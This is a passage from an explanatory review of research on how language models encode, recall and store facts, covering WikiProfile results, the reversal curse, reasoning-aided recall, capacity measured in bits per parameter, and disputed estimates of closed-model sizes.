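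A further experiment helps separate wording from content. The researchers replaced the list for each relation with a single list of 3.6 million entities, which still fixes the spelling but allows a person or a river as the answer to a question about a capital. Llama 8B kept 8.3 of its 12.2 points of improvement, while Llama 70B kept 3.5 of its 13.7. If the long list mainly fixes the wording, wording explains about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain and a quarter of the larger one's. The rest came from ruling out objects that don't belong to the relation.

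### Testing for a fact with its original passage

A constrained model still has to produce the answer from the question alone. Calderon and colleagues gave their models a much stronger cue, the text in which the fact had probably appeared during training. To build their test set, WikiProfile, they sampled the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out objects that the preceding text points to but doesn't reveal, wrote questions about them and used web searches to reject questions with more than one answer. A manual check removed 43 facts, leaving 2,150.

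In one of these facts, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten tasks:

- **Completion.** The model continues the Wikipedia text, which breaks off after "along with bassist".
- **Contextual question.** The model reads the same text, followed by a question about the bassist's name.
- **Direct questions, in two wordings.** The model gets the question about the bassist without the passage.
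- **Reverse questions, in two wordings.** The model has to name the band that Bobby Paterson formed with the three others, again without the passage.
- **Multiple choice.** The direct and reverse questions appear again, each with four options.

The first two tasks test encoding, and the passages for them have a median length of 100 words. Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The grade of a question $q$ is the share of its clearly correct or incorrect answers that are correct:

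$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

As before, a model encodes a fact $f$ if it passes either encoding task ($E_f$) and knows it if it passes all four direct and reverse questions ($Q_f$). Passing means a grade above one-half:

$$\text{encodes: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

The models answered the questions both with and without thinking (writing intermediate text before the answer). They did the encoding tasks without thinking, to reduce the chance that they would infer a fact they hadn't stored.

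### Storage and recall by size

The table gives the results for all 13 models as percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which gives the number of facts recalled directly divided by the number encoded.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |
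| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 49 |
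| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |

Gemma 3 is the only family here with published sizes. Between its 1 and 27 billion parameter models, the share of facts the model failed to encode fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it encoded but couldn't recall even with thinking rose from 13% to about 32%. These recall failures made up 13% of all failures in the smallest Gemma, 58% in the largest, and 87% in Gemini 3 Pro, so the strongest models have usually stored the facts they get wrong.

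Gemma 3 1B directly recalled 6% of the facts it encoded, while Gemma 3 27B recalled 47%. These figures, from the last column of the table, suggest that larger Gemma models have better access to the facts they store, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that size increases storage without necessarily improving access. Recall failures grew as a share of all facts because the larger model encoded five times as many facts, even though it was much less likely to fail to recall any given one.

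This improvement probably doesn't come from differences in which facts the models encode. The facts that only the larger model encodes are likely to be more obscure, which should lower its average recall. Lucky guesses on the encoding tasks affect the smallest model's recall rate more, because it encodes so few facts. But if 5% of all facts counted as encoded only because of guesses, removing them from both models would still leave recall rates of about 10% for the smallest model and 51% for the larger one.

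The choice of denominator also affects an older result. In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models*, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) studied models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They first found which LAMA facts each model could predict with a tuned prompt. They then trained the model further on a task that used only those facts, with 60% for training and the rest for testing. Given Uganda and "capital", for instance, the model would have to pick the sentence that names Kampala over sentences with the wrong subject, relation or object.

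OPT 125M predicted 34% of the LAMA facts and picked the right sentence for 82% of those in the test, so the facts it had acquired but couldn't use came to about 6% of LAMA. Larger models acquired a larger share of the facts, but this gap stayed roughly the same, and OPT had to reach 13B parameters to use as many facts as OPT 125M could predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues took this as evidence that larger models don't get better at using what they know. But they measured the gap as a share of all LAMA facts. If a model acquires more facts and the number it can't use stays constant, it uses a larger proportion of the facts it has acquired.

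Their test also differed from a plain question in ways that could widen the gap. Tuned prompts add information of their own, so some of the "acquired" facts may never have been in the model. After the further training, accuracy dropped sharply when the test contained relations missing from the training examples, which suggests that the models had partly learned how to do the task for particular relations.

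### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

WikiProfile's looser rule for encoding can by itself create a gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any of the six tests, independently of the others, whether or not it sees the passage. It would count as encoding 96% of facts, since $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, but knowing only 41%, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The results for one fact are actually correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

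In the published results, GPT-5 without thinking answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for 65%. If knowing a fact required answering only the direct questions correctly, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 can't recall would fall from 35% to 17%. So about half of the gap between encoding and recall depends on requiring answers in both directions. The encoding tasks test only one direction, since they always ask for the object.

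The other half is harder to attribute to the definitions, though the rule still favours encoding by requiring success on only one of two tasks rather than both. The contextual and direct questions are nearly the same, except that the contextual one comes with the passage. A model that answers only the contextual question clearly benefits from the passage, but it is unclear whether the passage helps it retrieve a stored fact or gives it enough hints to guess.

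The researchers tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess. For example, they told Gemini to reject "South Africa" as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. But they told it to accept "banana plants" as the object for a passage on Panama disease, a plant disease, and a model that had never read about the disease might still connect Panama with bananas. Gemma 3 1B can't have guessed more than the 14% of facts it got right on the encoding tasks, but a larger model has more related knowledge and could guess better. Testing passages about events after a model's training data ends could control for this, because every correct completion would have to be a guess or an inference.

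Calderon and colleagues also tested whether other choices affected their results. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to as much as 0.99 changed the exact percentages, but the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts and failed to recall many. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Eight answers per question were enough to estimate the share of facts passing a task to within about half a percentage point. Changing how partly correct answers were treated made little difference for large models, but the share of facts that Gemma 3 1B encoded varied between 14% and 22%.

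They also compared questions that stay close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones. None of the 104 statistical tests found a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. BERT was clearly more sensitive to wording, and its accuracy on capitals collapsed when the template used an unusual phrase. However, the WikiProfile rewordings were meant to sound natural, so they were a milder test. For the larger models, the direction of the question and whether the passage is present matter much more than the wording.

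### Rare facts and reversed questions

Earlier work had mostly attributed models' poor performance on rare facts to limited capacity. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Page views are only a rough stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smaller Gemma models, which often hadn't encoded the rare facts at all. Rarity therefore mainly affects whether small models encode a fact and whether large models can recall one they have encoded.

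However, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rates for rare and popular facts couldn't have been large, because both rates are close to 100%. Rarity has a stronger effect on encoding than on recall when measured by failures. The model failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an eleven-fold difference, while its recall failures were only 2.4 times as common for rare facts. Most of its errors on rare facts are still recall failures. This doesn't mean that rarity has stopped mattering for storage, and a test with more obscure facts might well produce more encoding failures.

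A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure that Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024 and called the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Smaller models mostly failed in both directions. In larger models, the most common failure was on the reverse questions only, which accounted for 40% to 50% of the facts they didn't know.

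Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall. They argue against the explanation that training on a sentence stores the link from subject to object but not the link back. In the multiple-choice questions, which gave four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could recognise Love and Money as Bobby Paterson's band even when they couldn't name it.

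The multiple-choice results show that the models have information connecting the two names, but not that they can get from either name to the other, because the questions included both. A model that had stored only the link from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson could check each band on the list for a link to him and pick the one that fits. Some of the wrong options were also easy to exclude, such as Friends Again in this example, which the question gives as the other members' former band.

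### Thinking before answering

GPT-5 and the Gemini models were trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that this reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that such models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, shrinking the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

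These gains are surprising because the questions don't need several steps of reasoning. The researchers considered three explanations, using the example of where the band Oasis played its first show (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester):

- **More varied answers.** Thinking could make the model try more answers, so that the Boardwalk comes up more often by chance.
- **Inference.** The model could remember that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there, and conclude that it was probably the venue.
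- **Easier recall.** Writing about the band's early years could give the model a context like the one in which it learned the fact, which then brings the fact out.

With thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini more often gave the correct answer in nearly all eight attempts. More variety would have made their answers less consistent, so it can't be the main reason thinking helped these models.

To distinguish inference from recall, the researchers compared facts that a model had encoded with facts it hadn't. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that weren't encoded, which fits the idea that it helps a model recall stored facts. But the definitions also make this result more likely. An encoded fact counts as not known if the model misses just one of the four questions, so thinking may only have to fix one answer, while a fact that isn't encoded will usually need all four fixed. A model that has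 encoded the Boardwalk fact also probably knows more about Oasis and Manchester, which would help it infer the answer. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison doesn't rule out inference, but they consider recall the simpler explanation for such simple facts.

Thinking helped the Gemma 3 models less than it helped GPT-5 and Gemini. The Gemmas weren't trained to think before answering, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This recovered about 4% of the facts that the 1B model had encoded but didn't recall directly, 11% for the 4B, 18% for the 12B and 21% for the 27B. In the three larger models, it made a correct answer more likely to appear at least once in eight attempts but made the answers less consistent, as expected if it mostly added variety. Larger Gemmas benefited more, but the much bigger gains for GPT-5 and Gemini may be due as much to their training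 as to their size, and this comparison can't separate the two.

### Facts that don't reach the answer

WikiProfile infers what a model has stored from its answers. Gekhman and colleagues looked at internal states instead, and in some cases their probe ranked the true answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. They also measured how much accuracy models lose by failing to produce such answers. Their three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average when they took the most probable token at each step. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe chose from 1,000 sampled answers, and to 32.0% when the researchers also added the true answer wherever the model hadn't produced it.

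Restricting the model to a list of valid answers, as retrieval-constrained decoding does, probably wouldn't recover most of these 8 points. When the researchers added the missing answer to the candidates, it never ranked first by the model's output probabilities. In the Volvo B58 bus example, BMW would stay on the list because it is also a manufacturer, and the model would still give it a higher probability than the correct answer.

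These results don't show how the gap between internal states and answers changes with model size. Testing larger models would have taken too much compute, since each question needs a thousand labeled answers. The gap varied fourfold between Llama and Gemma, which are almost the same size, so something other than size must have a large effect on it.

In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) studied a related failure in smaller models by asking them to name 200 everyday objects, such as tools or pieces of furniture, from descriptions that didn't contain the name. This tests vocabulary more than facts about particular subjects, but it raises the same question of whether a model lacks the information or has it but fails to produce it. Qwen2 0.5B named 30 of the objects, SmolLM2 1.7B named 148 and Phi-3-mini named 138. For another 65, 33 and 39 objects respectively, the models couldn't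 produce the name but could pick the right description when given the name.

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether information about the name was present in these cases by copying the internal states from a description into a neutral naming prompt and measuring how much more probable the correct name became. The states still raised its probability when the model had failed to name the object, but the increase was roughly 5 to 12 times larger, depending on the model, for comparable objects that it had named. A second measure, based on how similar the state was to the state for the name itself, found no significant difference between the two groups. Together, the measures suggest that the information was weaker but still present when naming failed.

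This evidence is preliminary, since the comparison rests on 15 to 34 matched pairs of objects per model, and copying the states for an entire description comes close to copying the description itself. The paper's main comparison tested whether a description and its paraphrase produce equally consistent states when naming fails, and the results were mixed. AI agents wrote the descriptions, ran the experiments and drafted the text under the direction of a single author, who did not register the analysis plan publicly. The three models also differ in training data and numerical precision, so the differences between them can't be attributed to size. Cárdenas Piepereit proposes repeating the test on models with about 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, ideally from one family.

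## How many facts fit in a parameter

Storing a fact uses up some of the limited information that a model's weights can hold, even if the model can't recall the fact. Information is measured in bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely options, and picking out one of $N$ equally likely objects takes $\log_2 N$ bits.

Suppose a model has to store the birthplaces of one million people, and each person is equally likely to have been born in any of 200 cities. One birthplace takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, so the whole list takes about 7.6 million bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 3.8 million parameters to store it.

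Predictable facts take fewer bits. A place's continent takes 2.6 bits if there are six equally likely options. If 72% of the places are in Antarctica, as in LAMA, it takes at most 1.5 bits on average. A model can also hold part of a fact. If it gives the correct one of the 200 cities a probability $p$, it holds $\log_2(200p)$ bits about that birthplace. This is 7.6 bits when $p$ is 1, 6.6 when $p$ is 1/2, and zero when $p$ is 1/200, which is a blind guess.

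### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li used this way of counting to measure how much a model can store. They again trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, using 10,000 to 10 million people and models of 1 million to 500 million parameters. Each time a person appeared in training, a program wrote a new biography, choosing from 50 templates per attribute and putting the attributes in random order. The program had also drawn the attributes at random, so the researchers knew exactly how many bits of information each person's attributes contained: 16.0 for the birth date, 7.6 for the birth city, 8.2 for the university, 6.6 for the major, 8.0 for the employer and 1 for the pronoun. The unrounded values add up to 47.6 bits. The work city adds no bits because the employer determines it.

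The models also had to learn which names exist. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes ($2^{47.6}$), and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses on a name and on a person's attributes. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct text. A model that has learned every attribute has $p_2 = 0$, which counts as the full 47.6 bits per person. It can't predict which of the $N$ people comes next, so the lowest possible $p_1$ is $\ln N$, which leaves $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits per name. With one million people that is 7.3 bits, and the whole data set comes to about 55 million bits. The formula leaves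 out the model's loss on the rest of each sentence.

When each person appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models of every size stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. If the data required 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned nearly all of it. Depth and width made little difference as long as a model had at least two layers. The result also held when the researchers replaced the biographies with artificial records that had 1 to 50 attributes and 10 to 10,000 possible values.

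The models could also answer questions about most of these facts, though models at the limit of their capacity lost some accuracy. Models that were trained on only one fixed biography per person, which can answer hardly any questions, still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, so poor recall doesn't show that a model has spare capacity.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They didn't measure the bits in those texts, but they put the combined length at about 20.5 billion words, so their claim holds only if a word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average.

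### What lowers the figure

The capacity of 2 bits per parameter is a peak, reached under good conditions. The table shows how it changed under other conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li report several of these results only as ratios, so the figures marked with a tilde are converted from them.

| Condition | Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 16-bit weights | 1,000 | 2 |
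| Standard model, 16-bit weights | 100 | 1 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits (int8) | 1,000 | 2 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits (int4) | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Mixture of 32 experts | 1,000 | ~1.5 |
| Mixture of 32 experts | 100 | ~0.7 |
| Seven-eighths junk data | 100 | ~0.05 |
| Seven-eighths junk data | 1,000 | ~0.8 |
| Seven-eighths junk data, useful text marked | 100 | ~0.5 |

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through the web could expose a model to Uganda's capital many thousands of times. With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, capacity fell by half. Architecture also mattered more at 100 exposures. Llama and Mistral models stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, mainly because their more complicated MLP layers are harder to train. At 1,000 exposures, they matched GPT-2.

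Quantisation rounds trained weights so that each one takes up less memory. Rounding from 16 to 8 bits destroyed almost none of the models' knowledge, so they held 2 bits of knowledge per 8-bit weight. Rounding to 4 bits destroyed more than half of the knowledge. These results come from one rounding method, applied after training, and other methods might preserve more.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones and sends each token through only a few of them. The models in this experiment used 8.8% of their parameters for each token but lost only about a quarter of their capacity. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the total number of parameters is therefore a much better guide to capacity than the number used per token.

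Low-quality data had by far the largest effect. In this test, seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared or appeared once. The models learned next to nothing about these people, but they stored only about one-twentieth as much about the people who appeared 100 times as they did without this junk. Most of the loss disappeared with longer training, so the junk seems to have slowed learning rather than filled up the weights. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Adding a special token before every useful biography, much as a web page might start with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The models learned to prioritize text after this token without explicit instruction.

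### Other ways of measuring capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They distinguish generalisation, which is what a model learns about the process that produced its data, from unintended memorisation, which is what it stores about the particular data set. To measure capacity, they trained models on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so everything a model learns about it must be memorisation. As the data sets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a value proportional to the model's size.

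The 3.6-bit figure measures storage of any kind of data, while Allen-Zhu and Li's 2-bit figure counts only names and attributes that a model learned from English sentences. Their models also had to learn the sentences' wording and connect each attribute with a name, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The two groups also trained their models differently, so the 1.6-bit gap doesn't measure how much capacity a model uses to learn language. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the list of birthplaces would need 2.1 million parameters instead of 3.8 million, but the 2-bit figure is more relevant to factual knowledge.

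Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until they reach capacity, then memorise less about individual texts as they begin to generalise. Current models train on far more text than they could memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Gemma 3 27B could hold about 97 billion bits, or 0.007 bits for each of its 14 trillion training tokens.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. They trained models of 20 million to 500 million parameters on a table of real companies, with facts such as a company's founding date or legal representative. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model could reproduce at least 95% exactly. For a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data), capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters. For a fixed size, it followed

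$$C = C^* - \alpha e^{-\beta E}$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs, $C^*$ is the limit and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Capacity levelled off after about 1,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35, the models could reproduce hardly any facts to this standard.

Repeating the experiment with Wikidata gave another straight line. Lu and colleagues extended it to all 15 billion Wikidata triples and estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, not counting its token vectors, to memorise them in 100 epochs. The largest model they trained had 308 million such parameters, so the estimate extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times as large.

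The estimate, which works out at 67 parameters per triple, also implies a much lower efficiency than the biographies do. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for 100 exposures, 67 parameters hold at least 67 bits, which is more than all the facts about one invented person require. Some Wikidata facts take many bits because their objects are long names or numbers, and the 95% rule doesn't count partly learned facts. It is unclear whether these differences are enough to explain the gap.

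Redundancy is another reason the number of bits in a set of facts can understate the room a model needs. If Kampala is Uganda's capital, then Uganda is the country whose capital is Kampala, so in theory the second fact takes no extra room. But when Lu and colleagues trained a model on company facts in both directions, it remembered about as few of them as when the reverse facts were about different companies. The same happened with facts the model could have calculated, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. The model saved room only when the related facts had the same subject and format, like a company's type and the code for that type.

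### Why capacity grows in proportion to parameters

A single weight matrix can act as an associative memory, which returns a stored value when it receives the matching key. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use this idea to prove that capacity can grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Give each subject $x$ a random key vector $e_x$ and each object $y$ a random value vector $u_y$, all of length 1 and with $d$ dimensions. To store the object $f(x)$ of every subject, multiply each value by its key and add up the resulting matrices:

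$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Multiplying this matrix by the key for one subject, say Uganda, gives

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The result is the vector for Kampala plus a little of every other stored capital's vector, depending on how much that country's key overlaps with Uganda's. These extra terms are noise. If all the keys were perpendicular, there would be no noise, but a $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ perpendicular vectors, so the matrix could then store only $d$ facts.

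Random keys allow many more facts because some noise is harmless. Recall only requires Kampala to score higher than every other object. Two random vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A stored fact adds to a wrong object's score by the product of two such overlaps, one between the keys and one between the values, which is about $1/d$. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so $N$ facts produce noise of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. Kampala's score is about 1, so recall works until $N$ gets close to $d^2$, the number of parameters in the matrix.

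With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the typical noise is 0.1, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 wrong objects scores only about 0.4. With 100,000 facts, the typical noise is 0.32, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 wrong objects scores about 1.4, which is more than the right one. This is why a matrix with a million parameters can't quite store a million facts. The logarithmic factors in the proof account for the number of wrong objects.

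The proof for a single matrix requires every subject to have a different object. When many subjects share an object, such as a continent, their overlaps all add to the same score, and capacity can fall back to about $d$ facts. An MLP layer has another way to limit noise, since its nonlinear function can in effect raise the overlaps to a power. Squaring an overlap of 0.03 reduces it to about 0.001, while a key's overlap with itself stays at 1. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP layer can also store facts nearly in proportion to its parameters, and small memories they trained followed the predicted trend.

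They then extended the proof to a one-layer transformer, which has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the object. It can do this if either the attention layer or the MLP layer has enough parameters. If attention stores the facts, "Uganda" adds to the scores of everything connected with Uganda and "capital" adds to the scores of all capitals, so only Kampala gets both increases. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLP layers can store as much as others.

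These results show that suitable weights exist, and that for the single matrix, one step of training is enough to find them. They don't show that large language models store facts this way, since their vectors aren't random. For MLP layers, the proof only guarantees a capacity within a factor of about $\log^{11} F$ of the optimum for $F$ facts, according to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). For a million facts, that factor is in the trillions, so the guarantee describes how capacity grows but is little help in estimating the capacity of an MLP layer of realistic size.

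Dugan and colleagues calculated the weights of more efficient MLP layers directly, without training. Their design has two parts:

1. An encoder turns each key into a short code for its value.
2. A linear decoder expands the code into a vector that scores higher with the right value than with any other.

The code can be short because vectors stay distinguishable when a suitable projection maps them to fewer dimensions. For some sets of vectors, the number of parameters grows no faster than the theoretical minimum, which is proportional to $K \log V$ for $K$ keys and $V$ possible values, as in the birthplace example. In tests, these layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' construction, and their size grew with the number of facts in the same way as trained layers.

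The number of parameters needed per fact also depends on the vectors for the objects. Dugan and colleagues measured how easily an output can single out one object from the rest, and this measure predicted the required size of both constructed and trained layers with an $R^2$ above 97%. They also found a trade-off between how many facts a layer stores and how easily the rest of a transformer can use them. This may be another reason why useful knowledge comes to fewer bits than raw storage, but they only tested one-layer transformers.

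### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If larger models hold more facts, it should be possible to work backwards from a model's knowledge to its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this for closed models whose developers don't publish parameter counts. This is Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author. The method, first published in April 2026 and later revised, works as follows:

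1. Collect 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as the founding year of a minor museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist.
2. Sort them into seven tiers of difficulty with the help of six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier contains questions that none of them can answer.
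3. Test open models of known size and average each one's accuracy over the tiers.
4. Fit a line that relates this average $A$ to the number of parameters $N$, and solve it for $N$ to estimate the size of a closed model:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta \qquad\qquad \hat{N} = 10^{(A - \beta)/\alpha}$$

In the revised version, 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters fit this line well ($R^2 = 0.91$). Accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. This is consistent with capacity growing linearly with size, because each further tier consists of rarer facts. The test's design also contributes to the straight line. Where their sizes are public, consecutive reference models differ in size by a factor of 4 to 15, so a model has to be several times larger to master the next tier, and every tier counts equally.

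When Li left out one open model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. Because the scale is logarithmic, one percentage point of accuracy changes the estimate by 16%.

The April version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. First, wrong answers lost points, but the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Raising these scores mostly helped small models, which guess more, and flattened the fitted line between score and model size, so high scores translated into enormous size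 estimates. Second, 131 questions were ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom shared a name with someone else.

Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan see this as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and don't regard the new figure as the model's true size either. Li accepted the criticism and replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. Li also listed 12 defensible combinations of settings, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers, leaves out 89 faulty questions and gives its estimates as ranges.

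| Model | Li, April version | Sturgeon and Chan | Li, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7T (3.2–29T) | 1.5T (0.3–8.3T) | 4.7T (1.5–15T) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1T (1.4–12T) | 1.3T (0.2–7.6T) | 2.0T (0.6–6.3T) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0T (1.3–12T) | 1.1T (0.2–6.5T) | 0.7T (0.2–2.4T) |

*Estimated parameters in trillions, with 90% prediction intervals.*

The corrections mattered much less for models well inside the calibrated range. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was estimated at 589 billion in the April version and 564 billion after the corrections. Few open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the estimates for the largest closed models depend heavily on how far the fitted line holds. The revised figures aren't stable either. With no penalty for wrong answers, Li's reply gave 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, while the revised paper gives 4.7 trillion. According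 to Li, removing the faulty questions changed such estimates by less than 5%, so most of this difference must have another cause.

Refusals are another source of error, because the test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. With thinking turned off, the estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes this drop to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

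Among open models of the same size, newer ones didn't answer more of these questions than older ones, even though they do much better on reasoning tests. This result held up under every check Sturgeon and Chan tried, and BEAR scores show a similar pattern. This is what one would expect if facts, unlike reasoning, can't be compressed much further, but it doesn't show that these models have reached their limit.

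### Why a ceiling doesn't show how full a model is

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models that trained on almost nothing but facts, saw each fact 1,000 times and had more facts to learn than they could hold. A commercial model also has to learn grammar, dozens of languages and programming, and many of the facts in its training data appear only a few times. Nobody knows how many bits of factual knowledge such a model holds, because any test covers only a tiny part of that knowledge.

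Models of similar size can also store very different numbers of facts. Li's line, which estimates a model's size from how many questions it answers, puts Nvidia's Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Refusals and other effects of later training may explain some of this gap. But if both models had filled their weights with facts and could recall them equally well, the larger one should have answered more questions.

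A wrong answer doesn't show that a model had run out of capacity either. The 7,731 facts in the standard version of BEAR contain about 36,000 bits in total, not counting the names. OPT 125M could hold at least 125 million bits even at 1 bit per parameter, yet it got only 16% of these facts right. It had ample capacity for the rest, but they had to compete for it with everything else in the training text.

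## Which facts only larger models learn

A model with spare capacity still misses many facts, mostly ones that its training text rarely mentions. Web pages name Kampala as Uganda's capital far more often than they give the birthplace of a minor Ugandan footballer. A small model might learn the capital but never the birthplace, while a much larger one trained on the same text learns both. Researchers have recently tried to measure how far repeating a fact more often can make up for a model's smaller size, and to explain why a small model fails to learn rare facts that it could in principle store.

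### Trading size against frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in one equation. They used the same prompt to ask 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

References are convenient because a program can check them. A service called SourceVerify looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with public catalogues. Matching details raised the score and contradictory ones lowered it. Another language model judged whether the reference fitted the topic. Multiplying the two scores gives a quality between 0 and 1, which follows

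$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the fitted values) and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. $S$ is a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

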